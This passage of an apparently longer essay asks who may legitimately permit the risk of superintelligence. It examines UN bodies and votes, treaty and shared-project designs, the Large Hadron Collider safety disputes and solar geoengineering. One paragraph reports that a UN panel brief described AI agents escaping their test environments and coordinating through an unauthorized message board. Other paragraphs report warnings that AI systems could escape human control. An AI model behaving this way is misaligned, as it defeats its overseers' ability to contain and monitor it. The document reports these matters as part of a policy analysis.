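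Institutional integrity requires a body to follow its procedures and pursue its stated goals, and the Security Council has a poor record of doing so. In February 2022, a day after invading Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution against the invasion. A permanent member with a leading AI project could likewise veto resolutions against that project.

Finally, outsiders must be able to check whether a body meets these conditions, challenge it, and get its goals revised. For this they need reliable information and people who can interpret it. The UN now has a scientific panel that could help, but AI companies hold most of the important evidence, and the panel cannot force them to share it. The Council also does much of its bargaining in private.

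On this test, the Council could have enough legitimacy to forbid superintelligence, at least with broad support from democracies, but it is much less likely to have enough to permit it. The test may even be too lenient for judging whether the Council could permit it. Buchanan and Keohane had bodies such as the World Trade Organization in mind. They accept imperfect institutions partly because critics can improve them over time, which would be impossible after a mistake that killed everyone.

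### Governments, peoples and vetoes

Even a unanimous UN vote would be an agreement among governments, not among the people they govern. China's ambassador votes on behalf of 1.4 billion people who cannot vote their government out. Elected governments have a better claim to represent their citizens, but those citizens mostly voted on taxes, jobs and prices, and few have had a chance to vote on superintelligence.

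The treaties that limit nuclear and chemical weapons bind populations whose governments never consulted them, and hardly anyone thinks those treaties illegitimate for that reason. But these treaties protect people from a danger, and even an unelected government can usually be trusted to want its country to survive, since its leaders would die too. Such a government is a less reliable judge of whether to accept the danger from superintelligence, which might give its leaders much longer lives and a permanent hold on power. A citizens' assembly convened by the UN could tell governments what people think, but it would not remove this conflict of interest.

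A separate objection is that the United States and China can each veto any binding Security Council resolution about their own AI companies, which leaves the Council with very little authority over those companies. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes on binding measures under Chapter VII.

Defenders of the veto can answer that no ban could work against the will of the United States or China. If the Council could outvote them, it would either pass resolutions that nobody could enforce or try to enforce them and risk a war between nuclear powers. This is a good defence of the veto over a ban, but it doesn't justify letting the Council authorize the risk. An authorization could pass with the votes of the five permanent members and any four elected ones. Those nine countries might have little more than a quarter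 of the world's population, and the other 184 UN members would have no power to stop them.

### What the UN has done so far

The UN's work on AI has mostly concerned information and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets governments and others discuss policy. According to a UN press release, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the two bodies are meant to promote sustainable development and reduce digital divides.

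An earlier draft would have gone further by starting negotiations between governments on a declaration about priorities for governing AI, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. In the final text, the Dialogue only feeds into a later review of the UN's digital policy. The new bodies also had to rely on the UN's existing resources. AP (2026) reported that only the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's 40 members when the Assembly approved them in February 2026.

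The panel became more prominent in September 2026, when it published a brief on AI agents and the risk of losing control of them. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the brief covered the Hugging Face incident and described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorized message board. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's account of that week, cites the panel's warning that current safeguards are "unravelling". The brief is important because governments that disagree about AI had asked for a common source of evidence, and this one did not come from a company or a rival state. But the panel's job is to inform governments, and it has no power to decide how much risk they should accept.

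AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Debate, the yearly series of speeches by national leaders. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. Declarations like this one express governments' positions but don't oblige companies to do anything.

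The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems was on 23 September 2026. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes warnings that such systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control.

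Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, told the Council that the race between companies was a choice. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying of the companies, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He also called for licences for frontier AI, which would give some public body the power to refuse them.

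Altman and Amodei also spoke, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Amodei proposed common tests, ways for states to check each other's promises, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. These requests are sensible, and common tests would help anyone who had to decide about the risk. But in Xinhua's account, neither man asked the Council to decide whether his company should go ahead.

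All five permanent members spoke at the meeting. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language news report (尚 and 谭, 2026), describes their positions, which suggest how a vote on a binding ban might go.

| Permanent member | Position on 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | AI should advance no faster than people's ability to control it, and states should write common rules through the UN |
| United Kingdom | Governments must make sure that AI is safe and that AI companies are transparent |
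| China | Countries should cooperate more closely and give equal weight to development and security |
| Russia | Humans must keep control of AI, but each state should decide how |
| United States | Rapid progress at the frontier is no reason to pause |

The United States would almost certainly veto a ban at present. Its representative, Michael Kratsios, warned that talks about AI must not "drift toward global governance". Russia might also veto a ban, given its insistence on national control. China's statement is general enough to be consistent with almost any vote. A resolution on a narrower subject, such as reporting serious incidents, has a better chance of passing, especially since the United States and China have made a limited deal on AI incidents.

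The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, in a debate about technology and conflict. Much of it concerned war, and Guterres told ambassadors that killer robots "must have no place in our future" (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). He also made his most detailed proposal for frontier AI (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). States would agree on minimum standards for frontier systems, methods for measuring and verifying the risks, and safeguards, with independent oversight. He said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, and that most states have had little say in the AI that will shape their futures.

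That was a debate and the September meeting was a briefing, so neither imposed any obligations. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) makes the same contrast in its title, and describes a Council that has repeatedly debated AI and issued statements about it.

### The vote in the Second Committee

A vote in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters and includes every member state, showed how divided governments are. On 25 November the UN reported that the committee had approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. (Two Russian outlets reported 42 abstentions.) The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

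Supporters and opponents of the draft were not arguing about extinction. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) summarizes the draft as affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development, and as supporting the panel and the Dialogue. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) adds that one of the draft's 13 paragraphs is on respecting human rights throughout an AI system's life, and that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. In Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), a report from Russian state media, the main message is that AI should not be the privilege of a few countries or companies.

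Western governments gave mostly procedural reasons for voting against the Russian draft. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, raised similar objections. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Some of these governments may also have been unwilling to support any Russian text.

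Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful role in setting the rules for AI. Zambia agreed that poorer countries should take part, but it abstained because nobody had secured the money for them to attend the second Global Dialogue properly. The lack of funding matters for legitimacy because a government that can't afford to send experts to a meeting has only a formal say in its decisions.

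The vote is weak evidence of states' views on the risk from superintelligence, since a state could support the draft and want faster AI development, or oppose it and want a ban. It does show that the Assembly is far from united. Only 58% of the states that voted for or against supported a text with no binding limits, and nearly all the rich democracies opposed it. A draft to accept or forbid a risk of extinction would be far more contentious.

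### A treaty to halt superintelligence

States can also act outside the UN. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft, would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, well below what it takes to train today's frontier models.

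A treaty like this is more feasible than a Council resolution in one respect, because it can work with the consent of only the few countries that have leading AI companies or make advanced chips or the machines to produce them. It also has a reasonable claim to legitimacy, since members that stop their own companies put nobody else in new danger, though outsiders might lose the benefits of an early success.

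Countries that have not joined have more to complain about if the members also restrict them. Under the draft, members would keep AI chips from these countries and could take protective action against dangerous projects there. Brazil might reasonably ask what entitles the United States and China to forbid Brazilians to do something both countries were doing a year earlier. The members could answer that the danger crosses borders, that they accept the same limits and inspections, and that Brazil is welcome to join. That answer would fail if they kept secret projects of their own.

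The hardest part is how the treaty would end. Its title refers to "premature" creation, which implies that there may be a right time. Whoever can lift the ban can expose everyone to the risk, including people in countries that joined for protection. If the United States and China could lift it by themselves, the treaty would only postpone their decision. Members can also leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Lifting the ban should therefore require much wider agreement than starting it, and a member that leaves should still be barred from using the chips it acquired under the treaty.

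### A shared international project

The other main design is for several countries to build superintelligence together. Researchers at Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford that studies the transition to advanced AI, have discussed a project modelled on Intelsat. The United States and ten other countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system. Members voted in proportion to their investment, so the United States began with about 61% of the votes. Its share fell as other countries joined and used the system more.

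This model is attractive if the aim is to get the United States to agree to any arrangement, because the country could share costs and gain allies without giving up its lead. If the project included the main rivals or could stop them, it might also be safer than a race between several projects, since nobody inside it would need to hurry to beat the others.

The features that make a superintelligence project modelled on Intelsat feasible also weaken its legitimacy. If the United States has 52% of the votes and ten allies share the rest, the allies cannot block it in an ordinary majority vote. If the decision to train a dangerous model needs two-thirds, the United States must win over allies with about 15% of the votes. That is a real check, but people in India, Nigeria and Brazil still have no vote. Intelsat could correct this kind of exclusion over time because a country that joined late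 lost only a few years of influence, but a country that joined a superintelligence project late might find that the important decision had already been made.

A project open to everyone would have a better claim to decide for everyone, but the record is discouraging. In 1946, the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, offered to place dangerous nuclear work worldwide under an international authority. Under the plan, no country could have vetoed punishment for breaking the rules, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and had built its own bomb by 1949.

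| Route | Who must agree | Power to stop the work | Claim to permit the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | Up to two-thirds of the states voting | None, it can only recommend | Weak, since tiny and huge states count equally |
| Security Council resolution | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Strong, if the great powers enforce it | Weak, since most states have no vote |
| Treaty to halt superintelligence | The leading AI and chip-making countries | Strong among members | Depends on who can lift the ban |
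| US-led shared project | The United States and a few allies | Limited to members and those they can pressure | Weak outside the membership |
| Project open to all states | Nearly all the large countries | Strong | Best of the five, but still from governments |

As a compromise, a few countries could pay for and manage the project, while a much larger group voted before each dangerous step. Many European Union laws already need the support of 55% of member states with at least 65% of the population. A world version might require two-thirds of states with two-thirds of the world's people. The smallest 129 states could not then approve a step alone, and China and India, with about 35% of the population, could block one together. The United States could not block a step alone, but it could still refuse to take one that the others had approved. It would lose the power to go ahead without them,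 and its statements in September suggest that it is not yet willing to give that up.

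## The Large Hadron Collider safety disputes

In 2008, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring 27 kilometres around in which beams of protons collide at almost the speed of light. Critics in Europe and the United States went to court because they thought the machine might end life on Earth. CERN had 20 member states, each with one vote on its council, and it went ahead without asking the world's permission. Most people today would probably say it was right to. If so, AI developers might hope to use the same defence.

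In *The Black Hole Case*, the legal scholar Johnson (2009) traces the dispute to a smaller machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. In July 1999, *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who feared that RHIC might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but added that the machine might conceivably create another object, a strangelet. He did not think a disaster was plausible, but journalists took up the story.

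### The feared disasters

A black hole is an object so dense that not even light can escape its gravity. In Einstein's theory, gravity is far too weak for colliding particles to make one. But some physicists have proposed that space has extra dimensions too small to notice. Gravity might then be strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to make tiny black holes. In 1974 Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off radiation and shrink. The smallest should shrink fastest, so one made at the LHC should vanish almost instantly. Nobody has observed this radiation. The critics feared that a tiny black hole would survive, stay inside the Earth, and eventually swallow it.

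Ordinary atomic nuclei consist of two types of quark, up and down. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contained a heavier type, the strange quark. If this matter is more stable than ordinary matter, a negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had turned the Earth into a very dense ball about 100 metres across. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, point out that this could happen only if strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to be dangerous, a collision can make one, and that lump is negatively charged. They thought each of these conditions unlikely.

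The third possibility, vacuum decay, would destroy much more than the Earth. Empty space may be stable without being in its lowest possible energy state, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. A violent enough collision might create a bubble of the lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

### Cosmic rays and dead stars

The physicists' main reassurance was that similar collisions have occurred naturally for billions of years. Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, sometimes hit the atmosphere at higher energies than the LHC can produce. CERN's main safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), estimated that more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> of these high-energy cosmic rays have struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two largest experiments expected about 10<sup>17</sup>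 collisions in its lifetime, so the Earth has already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, a much bigger target, has survived about a billion.

The comparison with cosmic rays is not exact, because a cosmic ray hits a particle almost at rest, so whatever the collision makes keeps moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on and their momentum mostly cancels, so some of what they make could be slow enough to stay in the Earth. This difference in speed hardly matters for electrically charged black holes, which the Earth would stop in either case. But a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass through without doing any harm, and then the Earth's survival would not show that a slow one was safe.

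Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, tried to close this gap by calculating how fast a tiny black hole could grow if, against their own view of the physics, it were both stable and neutral. The growth rate depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a black hole could not grow significantly before the Sun dies. If it is more, growth could be faster, but black holes made by cosmic rays would also have lodged in white dwarfs and neutron stars, the extremely dense remains of dead stars, and destroyed them. Astronomers can see such stars that are a billion years old or more, which rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there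 was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

This argument is much better than the simple one about the Earth, and it doesn't depend on Hawking's untested prediction. But Johnson reports that it relied on just eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected that black holes smaller than those Giddings and Mangano had assumed might pass through even a white dwarf. Giddings and Mangano answered part of his paper within 19 days and did not discuss the rest.

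Johnson is more troubled by how often the argument changed. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might, if there are extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN panel argued that Hawking radiation would destroy any black holes, but in 2004 William Unruh, a leading expert on that radiation, wrote in a co-authored paper that its existence was "an open question". The argument from the survival of white dwarfs followed in 2008. Johnson says that CERN abandoned its earlier argument, which is a little unfair, since Ellis and colleagues still expected Hawking radiation to destroy any black holes and used the white dwarfs as a backup argument. Unruh also said that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. Still, physicists had twice expressed complete confidence and then had to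 look for new reasons.

Each new collider also requires its own safety analysis. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, did one for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy.

### Who judged the risk

Brookhaven's director chose four physicists to review RHIC, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), and they reported in September 1999 that there was no reason to delay it. Three of the four planned to do experiments there. Three theorists at CERN wrote a separate paper that also found RHIC safe. CERN was a rival laboratory that might have gained from a delay at Brookhaven, but it was also planning similar collisions, which would have faced the same objections.

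CERN's director-general set up the 2003 panel, and one of its six members was from CERN. In 2007 CERN's management set up a group of five physicists to update the panel's work, and they reported in 2008. The published report lists four of them at CERN and the fifth at an institute in Moscow, though Johnson says the fifth was at CERN too. Mangano, who worked at CERN, co-wrote both this report and the paper with Giddings on dead stars that it relied on. CERN's own Scientific Policy Committee then reviewed the work. Johnson shows that the language got stronger at each stage. Giddings and Mangano had found no significant risk, the safety report found "no conceivable danger", and the committee wrote that the evidence excluded any possibility of danger.

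Apparently, nobody asked an institution outside physics to accept any remaining risk. Elected politicians could have intervened, because CERN's member governments could raise the matter in its council. But their advisers had told them there was no risk, so they had no risk to accept or refuse. As with the 1945 ignition calculation, people who wanted the experiment also decided what level of safety was sufficient.

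The physicists usually reply that they would die too, and that they love their children as much as anyone does. This is good evidence that they didn't think the LHC was dangerous. Johnson answers that the issue is whether they would tolerate a slightly higher risk than other people, because they stood to gain much more from the experiment. He compares CERN to a drug company that asks five of its own employees to certify a new drug, which would be a scandal. The comparison is fair about independence, but it would have been hard to find outside reviewers who understood the physics, because about half the world's particle physicists do their research at CERN.

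### The lawsuits

None of the people who sued got a court to decide whether the LHC was safe.

| Court | What the critics wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss court, 2008 | An order against CERN | Dismissed, because a treaty gives CERN immunity in Switzerland |
| European Court of Human Rights, August 2008 | Interim measures to halt the start | Refused in a short email that gave no reasons |
| US District Court in Hawaii, 2008 (*Sancho v. US Department of Energy*) | A US environmental impact statement, and a halt until it was done | Dismissed for lack of jurisdiction, because the US role in the LHC was too small for the environmental law to apply |
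| US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, August 2010 | Reversal of the Hawaii decision | Dismissal upheld, because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue |
| German Federal Constitutional Court, February 2010 | An order that Germany act against the experiments through its membership of CERN | Complaint not accepted, because it did not explain coherently how the damage could happen |

Wagner, who had written the 1999 letter, and Luis Sancho brought the Hawaii case without lawyers. Judge Helen Gillmor took them seriously, writing that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it should be settled through politics. The appeal judges were less sympathetic. They held that a speculative fear did not meet the requirement that a plaintiff in an American federal court show a credible threat of injury. They added that the United States was only an observer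 at CERN and did not control it, so its failure to write an environmental statement could not cause the destruction the plaintiffs feared.

The German judges came closest to discussing the danger itself. They held that a general mistrust of established physics was not enough, and that a complainant must explain how the experiment could cause the feared damage, even if that damage is the end of the Earth. Otherwise anyone could block research by imagining a disaster. The rule is sensible. The same court's later climate decision, by contrast, concerned a danger that scientists had documented for decades.

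Johnson, writing before the two rulings of 2010, thought courts would struggle with such a case even if they agreed to hear it. In one version of the American test for a temporary injunction, the plaintiff must raise serious questions and show that the harm from refusing clearly exceeds the harm from granting it. The end of the world would easily meet the second requirement. But to decide whether the questions are serious, a judge would have to follow a paper that, according to one CERN physicist, even well-educated physicists from other fields might not understand, and she might have as little as ten days to do it.

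Expert witnesses would not help a judge much in a dispute over the collider's safety. American judges are supposed to check whether an expert's theory is testable, but only the catastrophe the critics predicted could confirm their theory. Judges may also ask whether most scientists in the field accept the theory, but here those scientists were, in effect, the defendants.

Cost-benefit analysis doesn't give a judge a reliable way to settle the matter either, because small changes in its assumptions can reverse the result. In his analysis of RHIC, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the research benefits at $2.1 billion and the costs at $1.7 billion, and he assumed a one-in-a-million chance over ten years of an extinction that he valued at $500 trillion. That added an expected cost of $500 million and left the project with a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raised the yearly research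 benefit from $250 million to $350 million and lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, figures he considered just as reasonable, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

Johnson finds a precedent for stopping a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt. In 1946 an American appeal court considered a coal mine that might cause a landslide onto a railway. A slide would kill someone only if a train was passing at the time, which the lower court had thought too unlikely to matter. The appeal judges disagreed, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". That standard can't be applied literally, because railways also put lives at some risk and it would forbid them too.

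Johnson proposed that judges assess the scientists instead of the science. They can ask how new the theory is, how often similar assurances have failed, whether colleagues punish dissent, and who pays the people vouching for safety. Judges are good at such questions. Johnson thought the odds of a disaster were very slight, but he was uneasy that the safety assurances were not independent. A judge who followed his method could still stop a safe experiment because its defenders had behaved badly.

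### How small the risk must be

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) asked what probability of disaster would be low enough to justify an experiment that risks everyone's life. He found that almost nobody had tried to answer this question.

The theorists at CERN had calculated from the rate of exploding stars that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth in ten years was below 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> (one in 50 million), and called this a safe and stringent limit. Kent multiplied it by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He thought it obvious that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. One of the theorists told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the two numbers. But anyone who thinks a risk to everyone's life is at least as bad as the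 expected number of deaths has to do this calculation, and most people would consider a risk of extinction worse.

The Brookhaven physicists relied partly on the fact that the Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect it from cosmic rays, has not turned into strange matter. On their most cautious assumptions, the first version of their review implied only that the risk was below about 1 in 10,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later suggested how they might have made this mistake. If a disaster at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be e<sup>−10,000</sup>, or practically zero. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays should have made about one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e<sup>−1</sup>, or 37%. The Moon's survival was therefore strong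 evidence against a near-certain disaster but hardly any evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and Kent accepts that the true risk was probably zero. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) had found several ways in which the limits might fail, though none affected the theoretical reasons for thinking dangerous strangelets impossible. After his criticism, the Brookhaven physicists removed the reassuring phrases and refined their calculation, which lowered the cautious limit to about 1 in 100,000. Jaffe and colleagues write in the revised version that they "do not attempt to decide" what limit would be acceptable. They were right not to, since this isn't a question about physics. But Kent understood that the US government had approved RHIC partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt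 to get its approval again. Nobody with the authority to set an acceptable limit seems to have done so.

To suggest a limit, Kent started from British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the chance of an accident that kills about five people below one in a million per year. Treating all lives equally, the matching limit for killing six billion people is

10<sup>−6</sup> × 5 ÷ (6 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>−15</sup> per year.

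He then considered future generations. If ten billion people lived at any one time for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, extinction would prevent 10<sup>17</sup> lives. Counting those lives lowers the limit to about 10<sup>−22</sup> per year.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a looser standard, which would accept an experiment if it were less likely to destroy humanity than an asteroid is, a risk of roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. He took more seriously the objection that his limits ignore the benefits of research, which might include lifesaving discoveries. But someone who makes that argument is no longer claiming that the risk is negligible and is asking others to accept it.

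### When the safety argument is wrong

A limit like 10<sup>−15</sup> raises a further problem, because people make mistakes far more often than that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they really calculate it on the assumption that their argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

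P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The first part is the experts' figure multiplied by the chance that they are right. The second is the chance that their argument has a serious flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster if it does.

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is flawed, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The risk from a flawed argument is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. That is a thousand times larger than the report's own figure, and it would stay the same even if the report's figure were lower.

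| Risk according to the report | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2.0 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1.001 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.000001 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in a million |

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in a paper is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The CERN theorists' paper on RHIC had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom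 repaired the argument with a different method and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

The formula's weak point is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. A mistake in a proof that a bridge will stand doesn't make the bridge likely to fall. Jaffe and colleagues argued similarly that the assumptions needed to dismiss the evidence from the Moon would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the second part of the formula would fall to one in a trillion, and the report's figure of one in a billion would hardly change. Ord and colleagues call their numbers an illustration, but say they could find no plausible numbers that made the LHC acceptable without substantial further argument. They wanted a wider group than physicists to do that work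 before CERN relied on its report.

They also explain that using several independent arguments reduces the problem. Giddings and Mangano argued that black holes should evaporate, that any which did not should keep an electric charge and so get stuck harmlessly in the Earth, and that the evidence from dead stars rules out dangerous ones in any case. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. The first two rest on similar quantum principles and would probably fail together, so one in a million is a fairer figure, which is still a thousand times lower than the chance of a single argument failing.

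### Whether AI developers can use the same defence

CERN's physicists had strong evidence that the risk from the LHC was negligible. That evidence is a better reason to think CERN was right than the lack of any disaster since proton collisions began in late 2009, because in some of Giddings and Mangano's scenarios a stable black hole would take hundreds of thousands of years to do any harm.

The Brookhaven physicists calculated from past cosmic-ray collisions that the chance of RHIC causing vacuum decay was below 2 × 10<sup>−36</sup>, far smaller than the 10<sup>−30</sup> that Häggström would accept. Even with a generous allowance for mistakes, it would be strange to require a world vote on a risk this small. So the LHC is a reasonable precedent for the view that people may go ahead without humanity's permission when they have shown that a risk is negligible.

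The collider is a weaker precedent on who has to be convinced. Kent wanted risk limits agreed in advance, research done long before the experiment, and review by experts with no stake in the result. CERN had done serious research, but it had no agreed risk limit and its reviewers were mostly its own staff. Anthropic has done better on independent review, since it let outsiders at METR examine part of its Risk Report.

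AI developers can't make the physicists' main argument, that similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years without disaster, because superintelligent machines have no such natural record. The closest natural case may be the evolution of human beings, which led to the extinction of many other species. Developers can test their models, but a test of today's model is only indirect evidence about a more capable one.

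AI developers also don't claim that the risk is negligible. CERN physicists said the collider posed no danger, and a few outsiders disagreed. By contrast, Amodei has put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%, and he, Altman and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. If an AI project had a 1% chance of killing everyone, spread over ten years, the yearly risk would be about a trillion times Kent's limit of 10<sup>−15</sup>. With a risk that large, possible flaws in the calculation hardly matter, and the remaining question is whether anyone may accept it.

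A developer could answer that AI promises far more than particle physics does. Delaying the LHC by a few years would have deprived the world of some knowledge, whereas Bostrom thinks a delay in superintelligence could lead to millions of deaths a year. This difference may justify taking a larger risk, but a developer who makes this argument is asking people to accept a danger for the sake of the benefits, which CERN never had to do.

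A plaintiff suing an AI company could also meet the German court's demand better than the collider's critics did, by quoting the company's own leaders on how their systems might escape control. The plaintiff would still have to find a court with jurisdiction and, in the United States, persuade the judges that the feared harm was more than speculative.

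## Solar geoengineering as a case of asking, or not asking, permission

Solar geoengineering is meant to change conditions for everyone, whereas CERN's physicists said their machine would harm nobody and so saw nothing to ask permission for. In the most discussed method, aircraft or balloons would spread particles about 20 kilometres up to reflect a little sunlight back into space and cool the surface. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. According to the EPA, the US environmental regulator, Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991 and cooled the planet by about 0.3°C for a couple of years. Häggström thinks geoengineering is perhaps the closest analogy in the literature on consent to deploying superhuman AI, because it could have enormous effects on virtually everyone.

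It is less certain that a single country, or even a single rich person, could carry out solar geoengineering alone, though people often say so. Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Policy*, call action by one powerful state "technically conceivable" but doubt that it would last politically for the decades the cooling would require. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to gain control of the planet's temperature. Small experiments are much easier, and the people who have attempted them differ greatly in whom they asked for permission.

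### A balloon in Sweden

Most research on solar geoengineering uses computer models, and Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* calls outdoor experiments a "flash point". The best-known was Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, which David Keith and Frank Keutsch designed to measure how a plume of particles behaves in the stratosphere. According to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, the university set up an outside committee in 2019 to advise on it. A balloon would first carry the equipment up without releasing anything, and a later flight would release at most about two kilograms of material.

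The team planned the equipment flight for June 2021 from Esrange, a launch site in far northern Sweden. In February, the Saami Council, which represents organizations of the Indigenous Saami people in four countries, joined three Swedish environmental groups in demanding that the committee cancel the flight. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warns that the technology carries "risks of catastrophic consequences".

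At the end of March 2021, the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the balloon flight it was to launch. *Test Flight for Sunlight-Blocking Research Is Canceled*, by Fountain and Flavelle, reports that the company had consulted experts and other interested parties. It acted in agreement with Harvard's committee, which wanted public engagement in Sweden first. The researchers, the Keutsch Group, supported the committee's advice. Harvard cancelled the whole project in March 2024, and SCoPEx never flew. The objections clearly stopped the 2021 flight, but it is less certain that they ended the project.

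The people who sued over the Large Hadron Collider never got a court to rule on its safety. The Saami Council did not need a court, because the researchers depended on a launch site owned by the Swedish state and on a committee that Harvard had created.

The equipment flight would have endangered hardly anyone, so the objection was to what it might lead to. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Solar geoengineering Not in our skies say Indigenous groups*, the Saami Council drafted a letter for Indigenous groups in June, refusing approval for such work over their own lands and "in any ecosystems anywhere". They had a strong claim to refuse a launch over their own land. A refusal on behalf of every ecosystem on Earth is much harder to defend, for the same reason it is hard to give each person a veto over a project that affects the world. A farmer in Pakistan who loses crops to heatwaves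 might want the research to go ahead, and nobody consulted him either. Still, a technology gets harder to stop as more people invest in it, so the objectors had good reason to act early.

### Balloons over Mexico

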